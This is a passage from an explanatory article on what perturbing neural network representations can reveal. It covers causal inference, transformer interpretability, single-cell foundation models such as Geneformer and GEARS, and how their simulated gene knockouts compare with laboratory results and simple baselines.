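# When perturbing a model's learned representations reveals real causal structure

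## What changing a model can show, about the model and about the world

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record or overwrite. An intervention, or perturbation, is a deliberate change to a network's input or activations, made to see its effect. Interventions are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Biologists also use them on networks trained on measurements of cells, to try to learn which genes act on which others.

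Perturbing a model's representations resembles a laboratory experiment, in which researchers change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and observe the result. But here the thing they change is part of the model. It takes more evidence to conclude that the model works the same way when nobody interferes with it, and still more to conclude anything about a living cell.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each token in the text the model holds a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and revises it layer by layer. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based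 Language Models* (2024) gives the rule for one layer as a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head weights the positions it can read and brings in a weighted mix of what they hold. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. In a language model, a head reads only the current token and earlier ones, whereas an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

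Since components only add to the residual stream, its value at any layer equals the initial vectors plus the outputs of every component so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this decomposition as central to mechanistic interpretability. The decomposition also makes interventions easy to carry out. An experimenter can remove one head's contribution from the sum, replace it with the same head's contribution on another input, or add a new vector. Later components then take the altered sum as input, and their own outputs can change. The change in the model's output therefore combines the direct effect of the edit with the effects of these later changes.

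A model's learned representation of an input is the set of activations that encode it at some layer. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example of a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Researchers therefore often look for a property along a direction in the vector space of activations, or in a subspace of several directions.

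### What single-cell models learn from

A cell expresses a gene when it copies that stretch of DNA into RNA, which it can then use to build a protein. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each of many cells. The counts for one cell are its expression profile. The procedure destroys the cell, so the profile shows it at a single moment and nobody can measure it again later. Bulk sequencing instead averages over millions of cells, which blurs different cell types together.

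Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A gene regulatory network maps these influences with arrows from each regulator to the genes it regulates. Snapshots of gene expression mostly contain correlations between genes' levels, which, unlike the arrows, have no direction.

Single-cell foundation models are large networks, usually transformers, pretrained on the profiles of millions of cells. The essay *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* describes two of the best known. scGPT treats genes as tokens and is trained to predict hidden expression values from the rest. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked from most to least expressed and learns to fill in missing genes. Both tasks train the model to predict missing parts of a cell's existing profile, not how the cell would respond if someone switched a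 gene off.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, illustrate the difference between correlation and causation with invented measurements of two genes that have the same strong positive correlation with a trait. Knocking out the first gene reduces the trait because that gene causes it, while knocking out the second does nothing because it only shares a cause with the trait. It is impossible to determine from the correlations alone which gene is the cause. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen therefore define causation by manipulation. X has a causal effect on Y if, for some two values of X, setting X to one gives Y a different distribution than setting X to the other.

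The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X equals x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after somebody has set X to x. Setting a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, a gene's silence carries information about its regulators, unless a biologist knocked the gene out. *Nonparametric causal discovery with applications to cancer bioinformatics* (2023) explains that if X and Y are correlated only because they have a common cause, then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals it.

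The notation doesn't specify how a value is set, and that can matter. In models of how tumours accumulate mutations, "targeting a gene" may mean making a mutation in that gene lethal to any cell that carries it, or blocking the mutation's consequences. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) treats these as different interventions. The same problem arises in networks, where an experimenter who wants to "remove" a component has to choose what to put in its place.

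Pearl also arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains with medical examples. The lowest rung is association, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The next is intervention, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. The highest is counterfactuals, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Evidence from a lower rung does not in general settle a question on a higher one.

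The effect of a change is much easier to measure in a network than in a cell, because an experimenter can run the network on the same input with and without the change and subtract one result from the other. A biologist who sequences a cell after a gene knockout can never sequence that same cell without the knockout, and so has to compare groups of cells.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher finds some property in a model's activations, edits it, and sees the output change. This result could support any of four claims.

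1. Decodability: an observer can read the property off the activations.
2. Effect: changing the activations changes the output.
3. Natural use: on ordinary inputs, with nobody intervening, the model computes its output by way of this representation. The relation is part of its natural mechanism.
4. Truth in the world: the same relation holds outside the model, for instance between two genes in a cell. It is a world mechanism.

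*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), applies Pearl's ladder to claims about the model. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations at one layer whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. The common-cause problem also arises inside the network, since an earlier layer may encode something else that influences both these activations and the refusal.

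Experiments have shown that a model may make little use of information that a probe can decode from its activations. Joshi and colleagues describe how a probe can predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, with more than 97 per cent accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT's performance as a language model barely declined. Probes can also reach high accuracy on random labels with no linguistic content, so part of their accuracy comes from the probes themselves rather than from the model.

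To show that one part of a model affects its behavior, a researcher has to intervene. If overwriting the activations at a layer changes how often the model refuses, this shows an effect for the prompts and the edit that the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues hold that it doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or support a prediction about new attacks on the model. Other routes through the network might have produced the same change, and a direction that shifts refusal may carry several concepts. An edit may also create an off-distribution state, an activation that natural inputs rarely or never produce. The output then shows how the network reacts to that unfamiliar state.

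Showing that a model naturally uses a representation takes more than this, and the causal ladder explains only part of what else is needed. Joshi and colleagues place words such as "encodes" and "computes" on the counterfactual rung, since they suggest that this very output would have been different without the representation. For raw activations, that claim seems largely testable, because a network is deterministic and anyone can rerun the prompt with the activation changed. It is harder to test for a higher-level variable, such as "the location of the monument", because someone must first specify which numbers make up that variable and what should stay fixed while it changes. Separately, several hypotheses may predict the same results for every intervention performed so far, which Joshi and colleagues call a failure of identification. Moving to a higher rung does not remove this problem.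 A set of components that suffices to change a behaviour may not be necessary for it, and other sets may also suffice.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used wording that can be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. Typically, researchers had intervened on some components and then wrote of "the circuit". The figure is uncertain because language models annotated the claims, with only moderate agreement among them, and it falls to 47 per cent if phrases like "the circuit" are counted as names. The study measured wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

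Some researchers doubt that natural use is worth establishing. Neel Nanda and others defended a pragmatic view in 2025, arguing that researchers should judge an interpretability method by how well it does on well-chosen test tasks, whether or not it identifies the model's real mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail afterwards. The disagreement seems to depend on how much conditions will change. A claim of effect is enough for someone who wants to adjust a model's tone on familiar prompts, but not for someone who relies on an edit to keep a model safe against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

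Used this way, the ladder treats the model as the system under study, so it has no step for truth in the world. A six-step scale for results from biological models does include the world. A result reaches the first step if a researcher can decode some biological property from the model, and the second if a feature inside the model makes sense to a biologist. The third step requires that this feature provide information that simple predictors and known confounders, such as a shared cause, do not already explain. The fourth requires that editing the feature change what the model computes. A result reaches the fifth step if it carries over to other data, models or species, or turns into a tool that works without the model. It reaches the sixth if it predicts a previously unknown biological fact that an experiment then confirms. This scale is stricter than the four claims in two ways. It requires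 a comparison with simple alternatives before any intervention, and its top step requires a new fact, whereas a known one would be enough for truth in the world. However, it has no separate step for natural use between an intervention's effect and transfer.

The four claims do not logically imply one another either. A model may correctly predict the effect of a knockout through a computation unrelated to the biology, and one gene may regulate another without any model having learned it. The claims are ordered as steps in an argument from the model to the cell, and each step needs its own evidence.

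### A hidden common cause

A small example with exact numbers shows how an intervention can be right about a model and wrong about the world. In some imaginary cells a hidden factor Z drives two genes:

A = Z + noise
B = Z + noise

Z and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Genes A and B therefore each have variance 2, with 1 from Z and 1 from their own noise. Their covariance is 1, since they share only Z. The slope of the best linear predictor of B from A is their covariance divided by the variance of A, which is 1/2. A model trained on enough of these cells will learn to predict B as 0.5 × A.

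If we lower A by 2 in the model, the predicted value of B falls by 1. The model uses A to predict B with this slope on ordinary inputs too, so the claims of effect and of natural use are both true. But lowering A by 2 in the cell does not change B, because A does not appear in the equation for B.

More data would not help, since 0.5 is already the best possible slope. Examining the model more closely would not help either, because cells with quite different wiring would have produced the same model. If A drives B directly, with B = 0.5 × A + noise and a noise variance of 1.5, both genes again have variance 2 and covariance 1, and the snapshots are statistically indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The same holds if B drives A.

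| How the cells work | Change in predicted B when A falls by 2 in the model | Change in B when A falls by 2 in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Z drives A and B | −1 | 0 |
| A drives B | −1 | −1 |
| B drives A | −1 | 0 |

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen make the general point: passive observation of two variables cannot separate these three arrangements without background knowledge or further assumptions.

Measuring more variables can reduce this error. If the model also received Z as an input, the best prediction of B would be Z itself, and changing A would correctly leave the prediction unchanged. A third gene C, equal to Z plus its own noise, is a partial substitute for Z. With A and C as inputs, the best prediction of B is (A + C)/3, so lowering A by 2 lowers predicted B by two thirds instead of 1. With many such genes the error shrinks towards zero, which gives some reason to hope that it is smaller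 in models with thousands of genes as inputs.

Extra inputs can also hide a true effect. Suppose A acts on B through an intermediate gene M, with M = A + noise and B = M + noise. A model that receives both A and M will predict B from M alone, because A adds nothing once M is known. If we lower A by 2 in the input and leave M unchanged, the prediction doesn't change. In the cell, M would also fall by 2, and so would B. Whether an added gene removes a false effect or hides a true one depends on its place in the regulatory network, which is what the biologist wanted to find out.

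According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a model that learns from observations alone represents the associational rung of the ladder of causation, and causal effects on its predictions need not be causal effects in the phenomenon. They add that the two kinds of effect can agree when the analyst has measured and adjusted for the right common causes, or when the training data include interventions and the training method is designed to find relations that stay stable under them.

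### A stand-in for the cell, or the object of study

In biology, the model stands in for a cell. Researchers perturb the model because it costs less than perturbing cells in a laboratory, and they have little use for a prediction that doesn't hold in cells. In language-model interpretability, researchers study the model itself. Someone who asks why a chatbot refused a request wants to know about the chatbot, so the answer only has to be true of the chatbot. The slope of 0.5 in the example would be a correct finding about the model, but it would mislead someone studying the genes.

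Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found that which method is better can depend on whether the goal is to explain the model or the data. They compared two versions of Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One version breaks the correlations between inputs and credits only the inputs the model uses. The other preserves the correlations, so it may credit an input the model ignores. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts mortality, the second version still gave it importance because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

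They then compared the versions on two tasks. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they changed each applicant's features in the order given by the Shapley values. The version that breaks correlations lowered the predicted risk much faster, which is what an applicant facing that model would want. For the other task, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the version that respects correlations recovered more of the 40, but this does not make it a causal method. All the true causes were among the measured genes in this simulation, so spreading credit over correlated genes tended to rank more of them highly. With a hidden Z, spreading credit in this way would give some to a gene that has no effect.

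Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor may well want to know how a model behaves on combinations of inputs that have never occurred, since a bank's software or a chatbot might still receive them. A scientist who wants to learn about nature has reason to avoid such combinations, because no data shows whether the model's behaviour there matches reality.

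With CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, laboratories can silence or activate chosen genes and record what the cells do. Language-model research has no equivalent. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* presents this difference as a reason to test interpretability methods on biological models, where experiments can contradict an apparent discovery. This is a good reason so long as the experiments are used to check whether the discovery is true of the world. Knockdown data don't directly measure natural use. In the example, they would refute the link from A to B even though the intervention had described the model correctly. A model can also match laboratory results while a researcher's account of its inner workings is mistaken.

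### Scores and baselines

Researchers often compare a model with laboratory results by taking the number the model gives each candidate arrow between genes and checking it against experimental data on which arrows are real. A common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true arrow gets a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two true arrows have the numbers 0.9 and 0.6, and three false ones have 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the true arrow has the higher number in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

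An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the scores contain some information about the right answers, but not that the information is causal. For example, a list of 10,000 candidate arrows between genes might contain 100 real arrows, the same 100 arrows reversed, and 9,800 arrows that join unrelated genes. If ranking by plain correlation puts every related pair above every unrelated one, the AUROC is about 0.995, even though correlation cannot distinguish regulator from target.

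This is why results need a baseline, a deliberately simple predictor that a complex method must beat before its success counts as evidence. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* suggests a very simple one, the variation in each gene's expression from cell to cell. If that variation predicts the response to knockdowns as well as a regulatory network extracted from a transformer does, the extraction has not yet shown anything about regulation. A more demanding test is whether adding the model's output to the simple features improves the prediction at all. An extracted network may score far above chance and still add nothing, in which case its apparent success is an artifact, an effect of the data, the metric or the method that has been wrongly attributed to a mechanism.

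The right baseline depends on the claim. For a probe, the baseline can be the same probe trained on random labels. For the model that predicts B from A, it is the correlation between the two genes, which a spreadsheet can compute and which already gives the slope of 0.5.

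## How genes are perturbed inside single-cell models

Lowering gene A in the two-gene example meant changing one number. With a single-cell foundation model, researchers have to decide how to represent a knockout in the input and what to measure afterwards. This procedure, called in silico perturbation, simulates a gene's knockout or activation by editing the model's input. Geneformer is trained on observational sequencing data, while GEARS and CPA are trained on experiments in which researchers perturbed genes. scGPT can be trained on observational data first and then on perturbation experiments.

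### Geneformer's ranked lists

*Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology* (Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Geneformer, a model pretrained on about 30 million human cells. Its input is a ranked list of a cell's genes, not their expression counts. To make the list, a preprocessing program divides each gene's count by the cell's total, then divides the result by the gene's median value across all the cells where sequencing detected it, and sorts the genes from highest to lowest. Dividing by the median moves housekeeping genes, which nearly every cell expresses strongly, down the list. A transcription factor with a low count can still be near the top if that count is high for that gene. Genes with no detected RNA are left out.

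During pretraining, the model fills in the 15 per cent of genes hidden from each list. This rewards good guesses about which genes occur together and in what order, but it includes no information about whether anyone had perturbed a cell.

A researcher simulates a knockout by deleting the gene from the list, which moves every gene below it up one place, and simulates activation by moving the gene to the front. The model then processes the original and edited lists, and the researcher compares the embeddings, the vectors that represent each gene at a late layer. Because a gene's embedding depends on the other genes in the list, one deletion can change the embeddings of all the remaining genes. Those whose embeddings change a lot are possible targets of the deleted gene. The average of the gene embeddings serves as an embedding of the whole cell, and its change is supposed to indicate how far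 the knockout would alter the cell's state.

In a living cell, losing a regulator changes the levels of its targets, and those changes spread to other genes. The edited list keeps the remaining genes in their original order, so it represents a cell in which the regulator is gone but no other gene has responded yet. This is like holding the intermediate gene M fixed in the earlier example, which hid a true influence. The model also cannot distinguish a knockout from a cell in which sequencing missed the gene, as often happens with weakly expressed genes, because both produce the same list.

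Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, trained larger versions on about 104 million cells. The largest has 316 million parameters and takes up to 4,096 genes per cell as input, compared with roughly 10 million parameters and 2,048 genes in the original. These versions also put a special token, CLS, at the start of each cell's list of genes, and many studies now use its embedding to represent the cell.

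Earlier reports had questioned whether single-cell models could outperform a trivial rule on their own training task. Chen and colleagues tested this against a baseline that always predicts the gene most often found at the hidden rank. The baseline was almost never right, and a Geneformer trained on only a tenth of the data did significantly better. The model has evidently learned much about which genes occur together. But its training objective is still to predict hidden genes, so this result provides little evidence about interventions.

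### What a cosine shift measures

Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The simplest score for a perturbation is 1 − cos(before, after), which measures how far the embedding has turned but not where it has turned to. To add a direction, researchers choose a goal state, such as cells from healthy hearts, and average the embeddings of those cells. They then calculate

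directed shift = cos(after, goal) − cos(before, goal)

A positive value means that the perturbation moved the cell towards the goal.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a diseased cell has the embedding (4, 3) and the healthy average is (3, 4), so their similarity is 0.96. Deleting gene P changes the cell's embedding to (1, 1), and deleting gene Q changes it to (5, 2).

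| Deleted gene | 1 − cos(before, after) | Directed shift |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Q | 0.03 | −0.11 |

A ranking by the undirected score would put Q first, although deleting it moves the cell away from health.

These numbers have no biological units. If the second number in every embedding were doubled and the next layer gave it half the weight, the model's predictions would stay the same, but P's directed shift would fall from 0.030 to 0.021. Training does not favor either scaling, so a shift of 0.03 does not correspond to a particular number of RNA copies or loss of muscle force, and comparing it with a shift from another model or layer makes little sense.

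Researchers can compare genes within one model. *Mouse-Geneformer* (Ito, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test. Researchers perturb the gene of interest in every cell, then a randomly chosen gene in every cell, and a rank test checks whether the two sets of similarities differ. Some studies use a weaker comparison. In *TALDO1 promotes lipid metabolic reprogramming and immunosuppressive microenvironment remodelling in hepatocellular carcinoma*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted the gene TALDO1 in a dataset of 8,417 immune cells and tested whether the directed shifts differed from zero. With so many cells, deleting almost any gene might pass this test, because even a tiny shift is significant if it is consistent.

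Comparing a gene's deletion with deletions of random genes can't rule out that the gene is a marker of the disease rather than a cause. To obtain a goal state, researchers often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller labelled dataset, here to classify cells as healthy or diseased. The fine-tuned embeddings then separate the two groups by whatever distinguishes them, which can include genes whose expression rises as a consequence of the disease. Deleting such a gene may well move the embedding towards health much further than deleting a random gene would, even though switching it off in a patient might do nothing. Theodoris and colleagues found that the genes their method linked to heart disease overlapped significantly with genes whose expression differs in diseased hearts, but either causes or markers could produce this overlap. A plain list of differentially expressed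 genes is therefore an obvious baseline for any goal-state analysis.

Cosine scores are also hard to interpret when genes are perturbed together, because the scores are not additive. Theodoris and colleagues deleted GATA4 and TBX5, two transcription factors that work together in the heart, and found that deleting both affected their shared targets more than the sum of the separate deletions. They took this as a sign that Geneformer had learned that the two genes cooperate. But suppose each deletion turns a target's embedding by 5 degrees in the same direction. Each scores 1 − cos 5° = 0.0038, while the pair turns it by 10 degrees and scores 0.0152, twice the sum of the separate scores, even though the deletions have not interacted. Unless the analysis corrects for this geometry, an excess over the sum shows only that the deletions turn the embedding in similar directions.

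### Models that predict expression

scGPT, GEARS and CPA can all return predicted expression values, which researchers can compare directly with a laboratory measurement. scGPT's pretraining, like Geneformer's, includes no labelled interventions. For perturbation prediction, researchers therefore fine-tune it on data from Perturb-seq, a laboratory method that perturbs genes with CRISPR and then sequences the RNA of each cell. The model now receives an unperturbed cell together with a mark on the gene to be perturbed, and training rewards it for matching the expression of a cell in which that gene really was perturbed. The two are necessarily different cells.

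GEARS learns from Perturb-seq data from the start. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023) set out to predict the effects of perturbing genes that no experiment in the training data had perturbed. GEARS gives every gene two embeddings, one for how the gene responds and one for its effect when perturbed. A graph linking co-expressed genes shapes the first, and a graph linking genes with related entries in the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, shapes the second. In each graph, a neural network mixes every gene's embedding with those of its neighbours. To predict how gene B responds to a knockout of gene A, GEARS adds A's perturbation embedding to B's response embedding, then uses the sum and a summary of the whole cell to compute B's new expression.

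If no experiment perturbed gene A, its perturbation embedding comes largely from neighbours in the graph that experiments did perturb. The prediction therefore rests on real interventions on other genes and on the assumption that genes in similar pathways have similar effects. Roohani and colleagues note that GEARS does worse on genes with few neighbours.

Roohani and colleagues tested GEARS on two screens, with 1,092 perturbations in one cell line and 1,543 in another, and held out some of the perturbed genes from training. On the 20 genes that changed most after each perturbation, GEARS reduced the mean squared error by 30 to 50 per cent relative to a model that predicts no change, a linear model based on an inferred regulatory network, and CPA. They did not compare it with the average response to the training perturbations, which later proved hard to beat. For pairs of genes, the improvement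 was largest, at 53 per cent, when training had included neither gene's perturbation. GEARS also predicted the outcomes of perturbing all 5,151 pairs of 102 genes, and these predictions included a group of cells with unusually high expression of red-blood-cell markers. They compared that group with data from real red-blood-cell precursors, but did not confirm it by perturbing the genes.

CPA, the compositional perturbation autoencoder, represents each training cell as a basal state and a vector for the perturbation the cell received. It is trained to reconstruct the cell from these two parts, with a penalty for any information about the perturbation that remains in the basal state. To predict a new case, a researcher combines a basal state with a different perturbation vector. Basic CPA has no vector for a gene that was not perturbed in the training data, so it can predict new combinations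 but not the effects of perturbing new genes.

Researchers can also attach a decoder to a model that returns only embeddings, such as Geneformer. The decoder is a second, usually smaller network that learns to turn embeddings into expression values. If it is trained on Perturb-seq data, a good prediction may come more from the decoder and its data than from the pretrained model. Training the same decoder on simpler gene features would show how much the pretrained model contributes.

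| Model | What training rewards | Labelled interventions in training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | Naming hidden genes in a ranked list; after fine-tuning, telling cell states apart | No, in its standard use | Embeddings |
| scGPT, pretrained | Filling in hidden expression values | No | Expression values, embeddings |
| scGPT, fine-tuned on Perturb-seq | Matching expression after a real perturbation | Yes | Expression values |
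| GEARS | Matching expression after a real perturbation | Yes | Expression values |
| CPA | Reconstructing cells from a basal state and a perturbation vector | Yes | Expression values |

Training a model on interventions makes its predictions about interventions more credible, but mainly for perturbations and cell types like those in its training data. Geneformer learned from millions of snapshots of cells instead, so treating its predictions as causal depends entirely on assuming that it inferred gene regulation from co-occurrence. Laboratory tests of its predictions are therefore especially informative.

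### The heart-muscle experiments

Most of the early evidence for in silico deletion came from comparing its results with existing knowledge. Theodoris and colleagues applied it to fetal heart muscle cells and found that deleting known heart-muscle disease genes had larger effects than deleting genes for high blood lipids, which also matter to heart disease but act in other cell types. Deleting GATA4 changed the embeddings of its direct targets, the genes whose DNA it binds near, more than those of its indirect targets. Chen and colleagues reproduced the GATA4 result with the 316-million-parameter model. This result is encouraging, but a regulator may well be more strongly co-expressed with its direct targets than with its indirect ones, so correlation alone might produce the same difference.

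Theodoris and colleagues also made predictions that were not already in the literature. TEAD4, a transcription factor that they describe as a new candidate, was among the 25 genes whose deletion in the model had the most significant effect on fetal heart cells. They grew small pieces of beating heart tissue from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells returned to a stem-cell-like state, and knocked TEAD4 out with CRISPR. The 11 pieces of tissue with the knockout contracted with significantly less force per unit area than the 12 controls.

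In the second experiment, the team looked for treatments. They fine-tuned Geneformer on heart cells from 29 people: nine with non-failing hearts, 11 with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (thickened heart muscle) and nine with dilated cardiomyopathy (a stretched, weakened heart). On cells from other people, the model distinguished the three groups with 90 per cent accuracy. By deleting genes in the healthy cells, the team found 447 candidates whose loss moved cells towards the hypertrophic state and 478 whose loss moved them towards the dilated one. They then looked for genes whose deletion would move patients' cells back towards the healthy state.

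Theodoris and colleagues ran the laboratory test on tissue with a damaging mutation in the gene for titin, the leading cause of dilated cardiomyopathy. This tissue contracts more weakly than normal. They knocked out four predicted targets: PLN, GSN, ESRRG and HMGB1. They report that removing PLN or GSN significantly improved contraction, but do not report this for the other two.

Two successes out of four would be impressive if such improvements are rare. If one knockout in ten improved contraction in this assay, four arbitrarily chosen genes would include at least two successes about 5 per cent of the time. If three in ten did, it would happen about 35 per cent of the time. We can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, because the knockouts were compared with control-treated tissue, and the reported results include no knockouts of genes that Geneformer had not predicted. The missing comparison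 matters even more for TEAD4, because knockouts that weaken heart muscle are probably easier to find than ones that strengthen it.

PLN encodes phospholamban, a protein that biologists have long known to restrain the heart's contraction, so a cardiologist might have put it on the list without a model. That doesn't make the prediction less true, but the prediction is weak evidence that Geneformer finds things other methods would miss. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Theodoris was asked whether more traditional methods could have made the same discoveries. Theodoris pointed to comparisons in which Geneformer beat random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression. In the 2023 paper, those comparisons concern classification tasks, such as separating dosage-sensitive genes from dosage-insensitive ones. A corresponding test for the heart targets would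 have put the top genes from Geneformer, from a differential-expression list and from a random draw through the same assay, without telling the experimenters which set was which.

In the experiments, knocking out PLN or GSN strengthened this tissue. That result holds however Geneformer came to select the two genes, so it doesn't show that the model used a representation of how heart muscle works to select them.

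### Applied studies in 2026

Biologists now use the method as one step in longer analyses, often to choose a few genes from many. Ran and Brubaker (2026), in *A ligand-centered framework for γδ T cell activation in colorectal cancer*, looked for the signals that activate a rare type of immune cell inside tumours. Genes that differ between active and less active cells include causes of activation, consequences of it and unrelated genes. They used Geneformer to pick out genes whose simulated overexpression moved cells' embeddings towards the active state, then passed these genes to another program that infers upstream signals. They chose Geneformer partly because it has a built-in perturbation function, whereas scGPT would have needed custom code. The marker problem applies here, because simulating overexpression of a gene that is only a consequence of activation can also move an embedding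 towards the active state.

Other studies vary the procedure. *AI-Assisted Multimodal Transcriptomic Analysis Identifies a Senescence-Related Prognostic Signature* applies the same directed formula to Geneformer, scGPT and a third model, GeneCompass, with cells from young and old donors as the two states. Such models learn from similar public data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may appear. *High-risk pancreatic cancer pathology reveals a B3GNT3-associated glycosylation program* ranks tumour cells, rather than genes, by how far each cell's embedding moves when B3GNT3 is deleted. Both of Geneformer's main pretraining datasets exclude malignant cells, because the many mutations in those cells may change what genes do. Without further training on cancer, the model's response to a tumour cell may be unreliable.

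In *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Geneformer to simulate deleting seven candidate genes for this inflammatory disease of the spine in 15 types of immune cell. They had identified the genes using genetic data from more than a million people. They are unusually careful about what the cosine shift means, calling it "a computational prioritization metric, not direct causal proof". The average shifts ranged from 0.003 for ACTA2 to 0.027 for TBKBP1.

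Meng and colleagues followed up three of the seven genes in a line of leukaemia-derived T cells, using small RNA molecules to reduce each gene's expression. Reducing TBKBP1 cut expression of the inflammatory signal IL-6 by 76 per cent, and reducing XCL1 cut that of another signal, CCL5, by 82 per cent. Reducing TIMD4 changed none of the markers they measured, even though Geneformer's average score for it was more than twice that for XCL1. The scores for separate cell types fit better, since TIMD4 had its strongest predicted effects in myeloid cells, a different branch of the immune system. They had chosen TIMD4 for that reason, and they acknowledge that it isn't a true negative control, which would have to be a gene unrelated to the disease. They also didn't test the lowest-scoring genes, so the experiment supports two candidates but hardly tests the ranking.

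The liver-cancer study by Lv and colleagues contains much more laboratory work, including knockdowns in two human cancer cell lines and experiments in mice. This work supports a role for TALDO1 in tumour growth independently of Geneformer. But the simulated deletion was in immune cells and the cell-culture knockdowns were in cancer cells, so the knockdowns don't test Geneformer's prediction.

*Identification of diagnostic biomarkers for neonatal necrotizing enterocolitis via machine learning screening* relies more heavily on simulation. The disease is a severe inflammation of the intestine in newborns. For the Geneformer analysis, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data from seven infants to separate diseased from control cells. They used two more infants for tuning and two for the final test, one with the disease and one without. With so few infants, differences between individuals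 can easily be mistaken for effects of the disease, and the goal state includes those differences. The researchers then scored genes singly, in pairs and in threes, and defined synergy as the combined shift minus the sum of the single shifts, which ignores the fact that cosines don't add. A virtual knockout is also one more calculation from sequencing data. It can suggest which gene to knock out in the laboratory, but it can't validate a gene as the laboratory knockout would, even though the rest of the paper's title refers to "single-cell virtual gene knockout validation".

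## Predicted gene perturbations compared with simple baselines

The heart-muscle experiments tested five genes picked by Geneformer. Perturb-seq screens cover hundreds or thousands, so researchers can train a model on some of the perturbations in a screen and score its predictions for the rest. They hope the scores will also show whether the model has learned how genes regulate one another. According to the reasoning in *Do cell foundation models work?*, a blog post from the Budapest biotechnology company Turbine, a model that can predict how cells respond to a knockout must have built some internal map of which genes regulate which.

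This reasoning fails if a predictor with no such map scores just as well. The best-known test of this is Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They told Maier (2024), in *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects do not yet outperform simple linear methods*, that the work began when an anonymous reviewer of another paper suggested they look into these tools.

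They tested seven models. Four of them, scGPT, GEARS, CPA and the foundation model scFoundation, predict expression after a perturbation. The other three, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE, return embeddings, so the team added a linear decoder fitted to the training perturbations. To simulate a perturbation in UCE and scBERT, the team overwrote the target gene's expression with the value measured in the real perturbed cells. This gave the two models some information about the result they had to predict, which the team accepted to test them under the best conditions.

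### Two genes at once

The first test used a screen in K562 cells, a line from a leukaemia patient. Other researchers had used CRISPR to raise the expression of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then tested their predictions on the other 62. They repeated this with five random splits.

They compared the models with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that expression stays as it is in control cells. The additive baseline sums the effects of the two single perturbations:

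predicted y = y_A + y_B − y_control

Here y_A is the average expression measured when only gene A is activated, and y_B is the same for B. Subtracting the control keeps it from being counted twice. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so adding the two changes is equivalent to multiplying the fold changes. If activating A doubles the RNA of some gene and activating B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold rise. Neither baseline uses any data on pairs.

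An invented example with three measured genes shows how the scoring works.

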